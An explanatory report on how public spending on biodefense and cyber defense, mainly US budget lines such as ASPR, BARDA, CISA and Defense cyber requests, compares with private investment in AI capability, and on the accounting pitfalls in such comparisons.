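# Public spending on biodefense and cyber defense compared with investment in AI

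## What is being compared and why

Governments fund most of the protection against epidemics and biological attacks, and part of the protection against cyberattacks, while companies fund most improvements in artificial intelligence (AI). People who expect AI to make some attacks easier often compare these sums to judge whether protection is keeping up. The comparison is difficult because the spending goes to different kinds of things and is recorded under different accounting rules.

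### Three flows of money

Biodefense is work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) splits the field into prevention, detection, attribution (working out who released a pathogen), readiness, response and resilience. Much of the money goes to disease monitoring, laboratories, hospital preparedness and medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment for a health emergency). In October 2026, for example, the British government put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will help the country detect biological threats and develop vaccines with AI, according to Moon (2026) in *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million more,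 but as credits and model access rather than cash, as Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lab's total funding is therefore £100 million, or up to £300 million if the companies' non-cash contributions are included.

Cyber defense is work to prevent, detect and repair attacks on computer systems, not to carry them out. A lot of it is upkeep, and it depends on skilled staff. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the US government's expertise. The same month, Federal News Network reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, had given other agencies days to patch critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Public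 money pays the people who issue such orders and those who carry them out. Banks, hospitals and software companies pay for their own defenses, and AI companies have begun to contribute. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, is a $1 billion commitment to defenders of essential services, provided largely as subsidized access to OpenAI's models, training and technical support.

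AI capability investment is money spent to build or run more capable AI systems, including data centers, chips, research and staff. Amazon alone planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to Buntz (2026) in *The gunslinger's dilemma*. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. It includes the full cost of a data center that will train and serve models for several years, but excludes running costs such as electricity and researchers' salaries. A public health agency's budget, by contrast, combines salaries, grants and stockpiles in one total.

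### How public money becomes spending

News reports on U.S. defense spending quote figures from every stage of the budget process. Each agency first negotiates its budget request with the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, and the president then asks Congress for the total. Congress often grants a different amount. Some agencies also produce a professional-judgment estimate of what a task needs. This estimate disregards competing priorities and can be well above the request.

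Congress then acts through two kinds of law, as a Congressional Budget Office guide explains. An authorization sets up or continues a program and may name a sum that Congress could later provide. An appropriation makes money available for a stated purpose and period. For most of the programs at issue here, an authorization of $1 billion provides no money unless Congress also passes an appropriation.

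An appropriation is only permission to commit funds. The agency incurs an obligation when it signs a contract or otherwise binds itself to pay, and an outlay occurs when cash leaves the Treasury. Suppose Congress appropriates $500 million for a vaccine stockpile, the agency signs a contract the following spring, and the manufacturer delivers over four years. A table of appropriations will show $500 million in the first year, while a table of outlays might show $50 million. Both tables are accurate, but outlays are closer to what a company reports as capital expenditure, and appropriations better reflect what lawmakers decided. If the agency doesn't commit the money within the allotted period, its authority to spend it lapses, and Congress can also cancel that authority earlier.

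The US fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report by calendar year. Federal figures for 2026 therefore cover a period that starts and ends three months before the one covered by the companies' 2026 figures. This difference matters little when budgets are steady, but it matters more when AI investment is rising fast.

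Most biodefense and federal cyber defense money is discretionary, which means Congress sets the amount in appropriation acts, usually every year. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security, the public pension program, is set by standing law and mostly doesn't depend on annual appropriations. If regular appropriations are not in place by October 1, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically funds agencies at the previous year's level. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former senior officials and politicians, complained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) that reliance on these stopgaps delays money to states and cities and disrupts their planning, training and exercises.

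Supplemental funding is one-time money that Congress approves outside the regular budget, usually after an emergency has begun. The commission illustrates the weakness of this funding with Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects. Congress took seven months to pass the emergency money in 2016, and part of the response drew on existing biodefense programs in the meantime.

Biodefense spending is also hard to trace. The commission identified biodefense activities at 15 US departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution, and thought there could be more. A crosscut, a table that adds up spending on one purpose across many agencies, would partly solve this problem. In 2018 the budget office gave Congress no such table for biodefense, and each appropriations subcommittee decided on its own programs without seeing the total.

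### Attackers, defenders and time

A technology is dual-use when the same capability can be used for harm or good. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange gives the example of protein design, which can produce molecules that block a disease or, about as easily, ones that make it worse. Developers try to block harmful uses with safeguards, but *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that it is hard to restrict a dual-use capability without also hurting its good uses, and that users can cheaply remove some safeguards.

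Removal is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies are on thousands of private machines, the developer cannot practically recall them. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading AI model and its becoming cheap and widely available. Open-weight releases, falling prices and theft of a model's parameters can each end that lag.

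The offense-defense balance describes how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If it takes ten dollars of defense to offset each dollar of attack, the balance favors offense, and a government with ten times an attacker's money only breaks even. Moulange, drawing on work by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues that the balance favors offense in biology. A pathogen copies itself and spreads, while someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of vaccine. One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of doses. An attacker can pick from more than 1,500 known human pathogens and keep trying after a failure, whereas defenders have to guard against all of them and must not miss once if the threat is a pandemic. But defenders have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open.

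The balance between attackers and defenders looks less lopsided in computer security. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, an account of how the company automates its own security work, says defenders have two structural advantages: they can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use the newest models while attackers rely on widely available open-weight ones. The second advantage lasts only until comparable models become widely available, a period the company calls the defender's window. It illustrates the window with three curves that rise over time, one each for the best models, deployed defenses and publicly available models. The curves are a sketch and aren't based on measurements, so they can't be used to estimate how long the window lasts.

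What has to fit inside the window is the lead time, the time between money becoming available and the protection it buys being in place. The condition is simple enough to write down. Let *L* be the diffusion lag, *T* the lead time, and *h* the head start, meaning how long before the capability first appears the money arrives. Protection is ready in time only if

*T* ≤ *h* + *L*.

Suppose a dangerous capability becomes a threat one year after it appears in a leading model. If the defense takes three months to prepare, a government can wait until the capability appears and still have nine months to find the money. If the defense takes five years, the government must find the money four years before the capability appears. Software patches may resemble the first case and new vaccine factories the second, so the same yearly budget can be adequate for cyber defense but come far too late for biodefense.

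### The argument behind the comparison

A health agency's budget is worth comparing with Amazon's building program only if some argument connects them. The usual argument is as follows.

1. **AI lowers the cost of some attacks.** People with less skill or money become able to do things that once took experts. The evidence is in "How fast offensive capability spreads".
2. **The capability spreads.** What only the best models can do today, cheap or open-weight models will do later. The same section measures the lag, and the sections on adequate biodefense and adequate cyber defense set it against lead times.
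3. **Protection is a public good that markets undersupply.** Private buyers will not pay for enough of it. "Public budgets for cyber defense" and "How quickly money can move and who could pay" bear on this.
4. **So public spending on defense must grow with AI capability.** "Economic models of how much to spend on defense" examines whether this follows, and "What the comparison supports" returns to it.

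OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint of October 2026, makes most of this argument for cyber defense. It describes the present as a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, and it calls on governments to spur investment before offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI sells tools that defenders would buy with some of that money, so its support is weak evidence of how much governments should spend. Researchers with less financial interest also support the premise that these capabilities will be widely available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and conclude that society needs defenses beyond making models behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them.

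The third premise fits some kinds of defense better than others. A public good is something people can benefit from without paying and without using it up for others. Stopping an outbreak in its first city fits well, since it protects millions who never paid for it and whom no company could bill. Moulange gives a different example of market failure, in which the drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine and then essentially shelved it in favor of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. A company can sell a tuberculosis vaccine by the dose, so the problem is probably that many of the people who need it are poor. That is also a reason for public money, but a different one. In cyber defense the premise is only partly true. A bank that secures its network keeps much of the benefit, although its customers and trading partners gain too. Free software that thousands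 of firms use and few pay to maintain is much closer to a public good.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. AI also makes some defensive work cheaper, so a fixed budget might buy more protection each year. The conclusion is about capability, but the figures people compare are for investment, which is an input to capability and also pays for many things unrelated to attacks. Defense spending also need not match AI investment to be adequate, just as a fire service need not cost as much as the buildings it protects. A large gap between the two sums can't settle the question alone, but it is a reason to look at what the missing protection would cost.

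### Defensive acceleration

The policy idea that most often accompanies this argument is defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people so that they arrive before or alongside those that make harm easier. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized it in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm, but argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit does not automatically lead in the right direction. He gave the example of the ozone layer, which he said is recovering because countries agreed to restore it.

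He called his version "d/acc", with the *d* standing for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Buterin added the political argument that governments have less reason to coerce people when defense is easy. Faster vaccines, for example, reduce the pressure to go after those who spread a disease, and secure computers reduce the need to hunt down each hacker. For biology he favored air filtering, early detection and vaccines that local facilities could make within a month of an outbreak. Air filtering also does not require guessing which of those 1,500 pathogens will appear. Buterin thought "a medium amount of funding" could achieve all this, but gave no figure.

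Moulange, who wants the British government to adopt the strategy, says it involves choosing the most important fields, finding technologies in them that favor defense, developing those technologies first, and then delivering them to defenders. He thinks people neglect the last step. For example, a research group may publish a tool that could speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers want it or can run it. A grant for a defensive tool therefore doesn't amount to a working defense, and the delay between the two is unknown.

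Buterin found one objection, from people who work on AI safety, the most compelling. They argued that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defenses, and society must also slow the dangerous technology down. He partly accepted this in a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), where he supported legal liability for harm done with AI. He also said that if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

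Supporters of limits on AI and supporters of open release can both back defensive funding, for different reasons. Those who want limits expect that some models will be stolen and some safeguards broken, and they want other defenses in place when that happens. Those who favor open release need an answer to the charge that it arms attackers, and better defenses offer one without restricting the models. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, remarked that Buterin's essay brought together many ideas often thought to be in tension. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, and so did Hugging Face, the main online library of open-weight models. Many of the other signatories sell security products, so they had little to lose by signing. People who agree on defensive funding can still disagree about AI policy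 as a whole. One person may want a bigger vaccine budget because it would make limits on AI unnecessary, while another wants the same budget to protect people until the limits are in force.

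## Public budgets for biodefense

In the most complete official count, regular US biodefense funding was about $12 billion in fiscal year 2022. No single agency controls that money. A drug or vaccine against a dangerous pathogen may draw on four separate budgets before it reaches a patient, and a cut to one can halt a product that the others have already helped fund.

### From the laboratory to the stockpile

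The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, usually funds the early research, particularly through its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Nature's *Key US infectious-diseases centre to drop pandemic preparation* put the institute's budget at $6.6 billion and the share for emerging diseases and biodefense at about a third, or roughly $2.2 billion a year. The money pays scientists to study pathogens, monitor their spread and develop countermeasures. Without another funder, most candidate countermeasures would not be developed further, because large trials and factory production cost far more than laboratory work and an anthrax drug has almost no ordinary customers.

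The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), pays companies to take candidate products through late trials, manufacturing and review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By January 2026 it had supported 109 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee*. BARDA also runs Project BioShield, which gives companies a guaranteed market by buying their products. Since 2007 it has put BioShield money into 39 products, 27 of which have gone into the Strategic National Stockpile or into reserves that manufacturers hold for the government. The stockpile has its own budget, about $1 billion in 2026, to store supplies and keep them usable.

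BARDA and BioShield fund more than biodefense. They work on 17 threats that the Department of Homeland Security has identified, including chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Their spending includes treatments for nerve agents, opioids, radiation sickness and burns from a nuclear explosion. The budget lines don't separate the biological share, so counting them in full overstates spending on disease.

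Biodefense also requires detecting outbreaks and vaccinating people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs national disease surveillance and gives preparedness grants to states and large cities. Congress provided $735 million for these grants in fiscal year 2024. ASPR gives another $240 million a year to help hospitals prepare. These programs mostly pay for staff and exercises. They are easy to cut in a quiet year because the effects aren't visible until the next outbreak.

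The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a parallel system to protect troops from chemical and biological weapons. *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* (Donovan, 2026) estimates that the office in charge receives less than $2 billion a year. Soldiers and civilians can use many of the same drugs and tests, but the military also needs protective suits and detectors that work in the field, and it sets its own priorities.

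### The federal crosscut

Congress had no biodefense crosscut in 2018 but has since required one by law, which the Office of Management and Budget provided in its *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). The office counted $12,055 million in enacted discretionary funding for fiscal year 2022 and $11,273 million in the president's request for 2023, across 16 departments and agencies.

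| Department or agency | Fiscal 2022, enacted ($ million) | Fiscal 2023, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 8,237 | 6,689 |
| Defense | 1,315 | 1,720 |
| Agency for International Development | 1,156 | 1,217 |
| Agriculture | 527 | 593 |
| Homeland Security | 429 | 355 |
| State | 61 | 314 |
| Ten others | 329 | 385 |
| Total | 12,055 | 11,273 |

To build the table, the budget office asked agencies to list every program that advances the National Biodefense Strategy. If a program also does other work, the agency estimated what percentage of it was biodefense. For example, a laboratory network that spends most of its time on seasonal flu would also be the first to test for a new pandemic strain, so an official could defend counting 20 percent of it or 80 percent. The budget office did not publish the percentages, so outsiders can't check them or try different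 ones.

The office then divided the money by purpose, such as preparedness, response, surveillance and prevention. A program that served three purposes had its money split equally among them, whatever it spent on each. Agencies could not assign $2,898 million, or 26 percent of the 2023 request, to any purpose. This makes the breakdown much less reliable than the total. The report's summary puts about 90 percent of the request into preparedness, response and surveillance, but the figures in its table give 68 percent, or about 90 percent if the unassigned money is left out. The summary also puts prevention at 6 percent, while the table has $264 million for it, or 2 percent. Surveillance and detection got $635 million, which seems low given that every response starts with them.

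The total also leaves out classified programs and the supplemental funding that Congress voted for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. The 2022 figure does include extra COVID-19 services at the health department during the Omicron wave, so it is probably a high baseline for an ordinary year. The Office of Management and Budget cited these services as one reason the 2023 request was $782 million lower, along with multiyear projects that agencies had paid for up front in 2022 and the timing of stockpile contracts.

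The law requires the budget office to send the analysis to Congress with the president's budget. The 2023 budget came out in March 2022, but the analysis came out in January 2023, days after Congress had finished the 2023 appropriations. Lawmakers therefore chose the amounts without the analysis meant to inform them. The budget office promised better categories in later editions, but none appears to be public. The old figures can't simply be carried forward, because the Agency for International Development, the third-largest contributor in 2022, shut down in 2025.

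In a partial tally for 2026, ASPR's $3.7 billion, NIAID's roughly $2.2 billion and the defense office's just under $2 billion add up to a little less than $8 billion. This includes chemical and nuclear work that isn't biodefense, and omits the CDC and the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and State. Regular US biodefense spending is therefore probably still around $10 billion a year, but the tally is too rough to show whether spending has risen or fallen since 2022.

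### The preparedness agency's budget

ASPR's own budget lines are more exact, and its *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* lists figures for three years. The last column below comes from the agency's adjusted figures, which remove the effect of moving staff costs from one line to another.

| Line ($ million) | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Like-for-like change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
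| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 | −290 |
| Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | 725 | −125 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 | 0 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 | 0 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 10 | 10 | 327 | +325 |
| Health Care Readiness and Recovery | 305 | 307 | 30 | −277 |
| Whole agency | 3,628 | 3,693 | 3,337 | −356 |

The administration's proposal would cut BARDA's funding by $290 million, or 28 percent of its 2026 budget. BARDA's budget line shows a larger drop of $396 million, or 38 percent, because the administration wants to pay about $106 million of salaries and expenses from a new central account. The stockpile's line drops by $62 million, but there is no cut once its staff costs are added back.

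The line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow more than thirtyfold, but ASPR wants the increase for a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the raw materials of essential medicines, so that the country depends less on foreign suppliers. The reserve could help in a pandemic that interrupts trade, but it would do little to produce a vaccine against a new virus, which is closer to what BARDA does. The line's growth is therefore misleading, because the administration proposed cutting the development and purchase of countermeasures by $415 million in the same year.

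BARDA's 2025 budget was $1.0 billion for advanced development alone, or $2.148 billion including BioShield ($825 million) and pandemic influenza ($308 million). The narrower figure is the better measure of what the government spends on developing new products, since the broader one also covers buying them. By the broader definition, the budget was $2.208 billion in 2026, and the 2027 request would reduce it to about $1.793 billion, including staff costs. Comparing the broader figure for one year ($2.1 billion) with the narrower figure for another ($654 million) would wrongly suggest a collapse.

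The effect of the cut is hard to judge from BARDA's targets. The agency aims for four newly licensed countermeasures in 2027, the same as in 2026, with over a quarter less money. In fiscal year 2025 it beat that target with ten, some of which it had paid for with supplemental funding. A product licensed in 2025 may reflect spending from many years before, so the effect of a 2027 cut would show up in the 2030s. BARDA missed its other main target for 2025, to have one new product ready for emergency authorization.

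The readiness programs would take the largest proportional cuts. The request would eliminate $240 million in hospital preparedness grants, along with the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers that costs $6 million a year. The administration argues that federal and state programs duplicate each other and that states should take on more. States could in principle replace the money, but because outbreaks cross state lines, gaps in one state's preparedness could affect others.

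The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Bill* adds $105 million for the research, development and purchase of countermeasures, which puts that funding about $520 million above the president's request. Both the committee and the president would cut hospital preparedness. According to R&D World, the bill takes $237 million from it and lowers ASPR's total by $44 million, to about $3.65 billion. The committee approved the bill along party lines on June 9, 2026, according to NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026).

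The Senate committee's bill for health, labor and education provides $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The House bill provides $189.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The extra $20.6 billion makes it easier for the Senate committee to spare ASPR, though the same money must also fund schools, job training and cancer research.

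The president's budget requests have been a poor guide to what Congress provides, so a proposed biodefense cut is weak evidence that funding will fall. For 2026 the president asked for $2,826 million for ASPR. The House proposed $3,510 million, the Senate proposed $3,617 million, and Congress provided $3,693 million, 31 percent more than the request and more than either chamber had first proposed. For 2025 the request was $3,768 million and Congress provided $3,628 million.

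### The dispute over NIH money

Money that Congress appropriates to one agency can also end up with another. In early August 2026, NIH and the Defense Department signed an agreement under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for goods or services (Edwards 2026, *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*). The public learned of the agreement a month later, when Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee objected.

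Under the Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, NIH and the defense office agree on a research agenda. NIH places an order and transfers the money, which the defense office uses to award contracts and grants for drugs, tests and protective equipment. NIH makes the final decision on what civilian products must do, and the defense office does so for products for troops. NIH must make sure that each order fits its own legal powers, and it also pays for the defense staff who manage the work. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice. The list of products in the statement of purpose omits vaccines, although a clause on "other medical countermeasures" could cover them.

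Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, called this an attempt to "siphon research funds away from NIH". She said in the committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense Activities* (2026) that billions of dollars were at stake, and demanded that the administration end the agreement. She linked the agreement to the cost of the war with Iran and argued that the military already has its own money for countermeasures. NIH had disclosed the agreement only after Democrats on the committee pressed for information. Senator Murray's office said that decisions like this belong in the annual appropriations process.

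NIH director Jay Bhattacharya rejected that account. He said that NIAID would lead the work and that all of it would be "100% aligned with our public health mission", according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. He expected the projects to benefit civilians and members of the military.

The dispute is partly about an amount of money that nobody has published. Gould (2026) noted in *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use* that, on the day the dispute became public, it was unclear how much money was involved or what it would buy. Nature's *Revealed* (2026) put it at hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of projects. A senior NIH official told Nature, in a passage that the DC Sociological Society reposted, that the agency hoped to settle the list by the end of September, when some of its funds would expire. Donovan,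 who does advocacy for a science group and used to draft such agreements in government, pointed out that the text sets no upper limit and refers to NIH as a whole. He calculated that almost half a trillion dollars could move over ten years. That would take the entire NIH budget, including its cancer and heart research, even though the agreement covers only countermeasures. Nature's figure is therefore far more plausible for the near term, although Donovan is right that the agreement does not cap the amount.

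Earlier in 2026, NIAID's leaders had announced that they would give less weight to biodefense and pandemic preparedness and more to diseases that already affect Americans. *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* (Kozlov, 2026) reports that NIH had also lost almost 20 percent of its 2024 workforce. Ars Technica's *NIH to use part of its budget to pay for Department of Defense research* notes how odd it is that NIH would pay the military for work its own leaders had rejected. The transfer may save some of these projects if NIAID was going to drop them anyway. Otherwise, civilian research loses control of the money and may lose some of the work too.

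A budget total that covers several agencies could count the same $300 million twice, because Congress appropriated the money to NIH but the defense office will sign the contracts under the agreement. The agreement does not increase total biodefense funding.

### Emergency money since 2001

The modern U.S. biodefense budget dates from autumn 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators weeks after the September 11 attacks. By early 2006 the government had spent or allocated more than $36 billion on biodefense across 11 departments and agencies, according to an analysis by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. Only 2 percent of that money went to stopping other countries and terrorists from getting or using biological weapons. The 2004 law that created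 Project BioShield made an unusually long commitment, setting aside $5.6 billion for ten years of purchases so that companies could expect a buyer. After that, BioShield went back to yearly appropriations.

After that, the large sums followed outbreaks. Congress approved about $6 billion for pandemic influenza in 2005 and 2006, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, and nearly $8 billion in 2009 for the H1N1 flu pandemic. It provided $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, months after the epidemic in West Africa was out of control. For Zika in 2016, it provided $1.1 billion of the $1.9 billion that President Obama had requested. The first COVID-19 law, in March 2020, provided $8.3 billion. Five more relief laws followed, and the six together came to about $4.6 trillion, though most of that supported households and businesses.

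Regular U.S. biodefense spending appears to have changed little between fiscal years 2007 and 2022, after inflation, despite several epidemics and a catastrophic pandemic. President Bush requested $8 billion for 2007, or about $11.3 billion in 2022 prices. The budget office's figure for 2022 was $12.1 billion, including COVID-19 services. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions and cover different numbers of agencies. Funding for some programs fell. Hospital preparedness received about $515 million a year in the early 2000s, while the broader budget line that now includes it received $307 million in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

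In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, on top of the regular annual biodefense budget of $11.3 billion. The health department would have received $81.7 billion, divided among ASPR, the CDC, the FDA and NIH, and the State Department and the Agency for International Development would have received the other $6.5 billion. The request averaged $17.6 billion a year, more than the regular biodefense budget. The administration asked for it as mandatory spending to keep it out of the yearly negotiations that had weakened earlier programs. Congress never enacted the request, but some comparisons still count it as actual spending.

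Emergency supplemental funds paid for some of BARDA's approved products, and BARDA later built on its Ebola work to bring drugs and vaccines for the related Sudan and Marburg viruses into human trials. Emergency money can also speed up a product that is already partly developed. It is much less useful for keeping trained laboratory staff for ten years, because a state that hires people with one-time money has to let them go when the money runs out. Averaging the emergency sums over the years since 2001 would make US biodefense look far better funded than it has been in most of those years.

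### Britain, Europe and the international funds

Britain publishes a total for its biosecurity spending but no detailed breakdown across departments. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy put government spending at about £1.5 billion a year, or around £22 (close to $30) per resident. The US figure for 2022 was about $36 per resident. Both figures depend heavily on what officials chose to include, so the two countries may well be making a similar effort. Public funding for the AI Biosecurity Lab equals less than a month of Britain's annual total.

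The European Union's main contribution is the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, which the European Commission set up in 2021 with €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. That is €1 billion a year, about the size of BARDA's budget line, for a population a third larger than that of the United States. This excludes spending by national governments, which run the health services, laboratories and many of the stockpiles. No public table adds their spending together, so a total for Europe would be mostly guesswork.

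Two international funds cover work that rich countries have little reason to pay for alone. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps poorer countries build laboratories, surveillance and a health workforce. Its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, totaled $885 million for 75 countries, or about $12 million each. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays for vaccines that have no commercial market. It asked donors for $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and they pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit in March 2022. These sums overlap with the national ones, since governments that give to CEPI usually count the gift in their own budgets.

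The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested how much such spending can achieve. CIDRAP reported 6,686 confirmed cases and 3,226 deaths in what had become the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. The World Health Organization was asking for 5,000 more workers and 1,600 more treatment beds, and some of the health workers already there had not been paid.

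## Public budgets for cyber defense

The US government spends about twice as much on cyber defense as on biodefense, and most of the cyber defense money protects its own computers. For fiscal year 2026, civilian agencies expected to spend about $12.5 billion on cybersecurity, and the Defense Department requested $9.1 billion. Private organizations spend several times as much as the government on their own cybersecurity, whereas governments are the main customers for most biodefense products.

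### What the money is for

Public cyber money has four main uses. Most of it secures the government's own networks, which hold data such as tax records and soldiers' email. A smaller amount helps outside owners of infrastructure, such as water utilities, hospitals and county election offices. Military cyber spending pays for both breaking into foreign networks and defending American ones. Spending on research and standards produces methods that anyone can copy. Spending on one use can't easily replace spending on another, since a better firewall at the Department of Veterans Affairs doesn't protect a water utility in Ohio.

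The Office of Management and Budget's yearly table of civilian cyber spending is organized by agency, so any split by purpose is an estimate. The total is $12,455 million for 2026 and $12,228 million in the request for 2027, a drop of 1.8 percent. According to GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security accounts for just over $3.0 billion of the 2027 request, about a quarter, including much of CISA's budget. The Justice Department comes next with $1.3 billion, followed by Energy and Veterans Affairs with nearly $1.1 billion each. Agencies other than Homeland Security account for about $9.2 billion in total, most of which probably goes to protecting their own systems, although Justice also investigates hackers.

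The proposed drop of $227 million is smaller than the usual revisions to these figures. The White House first requested $11.7 billion for 2026 and now expects agencies to spend $12.5 billion. It has also lowered its 2025 estimate by about $300 million. The drop looks more meaningful beside the civilian technology budget, which would grow from $67.9 billion to $75.7 billion, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Agencies would have slightly less money to protect more technology, with cyber spending falling from about 18 percent of that budget to 16 percent.

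Research and standards get the least money and attention. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards that federal agencies, banks and software companies use. The White House wants to cut $993 million from NIST, though FedScoop noted that Congress has largely ignored similar proposals in the past. Most of NIST's work is unrelated to cyber defense, so the size of the cut is a poor measure of what security standards would lose.

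### Military cyber spending

The Defense Department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (Department of War, 2026) lists a request of $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities", up from $15.1 billion the year before. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported a breakdown of the new request, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) breaks down the earlier one by the same categories.

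| $ billion | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.1 | 12.1 | +33% |
| Cyberspace operations | 5.4 | 7.7 | +43% |
| Research and development | 0.6 | 0.6 | +3% |
| Total | 15.1 | 20.5 | +36% |

About 59 percent of the 2027 request is for cybersecurity, which includes securing weapons systems, replacing old encryption and helping military contractors protect their networks. That is the lowest reasonable figure for the defensive share, because "operations" also includes some defense. In "hunt forward" missions, for example, American teams search partner countries' networks for intruders. The department doesn't publish a split between offensive and defensive operations, and many of the details are classified. If half of the operations money were defensive, the defensive share would be just under 80 percent. The $12.1 billion for cybersecurity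 is the safer figure to compare with AI investment, since the rest of the request pays for an unknown amount of offense.

Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, would get $4.1 billion of the operations money, up from $2.6 billion. At a House hearing that MeriTalk covered, Representative Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, still questioned whether the funding matched the urgency of the threat. Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, replied that the department wants people with deeper skills more than a larger force.

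MeriTalk, using early budget documents, reported a different total of $11.3 billion for the same budget, including only about $2.1 billion for Cyber Command, in discretionary money. Neither total is necessarily wrong, but comparing $15.1 billion for 2026 with $11.3 billion for 2027 would misleadingly show a steep cut, when the administration wants to raise the budget by a third. The department's total also includes classified programs, which the federal biodefense crosscut leaves out, so part of the gap between the two fields comes from differences in what is counted.

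### One proposed cut, several sizes

CISA is the agency most involved in helping organizations outside the federal government. It received $2,873 million in 2025 and $2,605 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The president requested $2,487 million for 2027. News reports described the proposed cut as $707 million, $386 million or $361 million, depending on which document the reporter read.

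| Reported or implied cut | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $707 million | Program cuts, before any additions |
| $386 million | The whole request against the 2025 level |
| $361 million | The main operating account alone, against the 2025 level |
| $118 million | The whole request against what Congress provided for 2026 |
| About $440 million | The same, without programs moved in from another office |

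The largest figure comes from the White House's budget summary. CISA's proposed program cuts add up to roughly that amount, and about $600 million of them are listed under a single heading for efficiencies. The $386 million figure is the net cut after additions and transfers. It is measured against the 2025 level because Congress hadn't yet passed the 2026 appropriation when the White House wrote the request.

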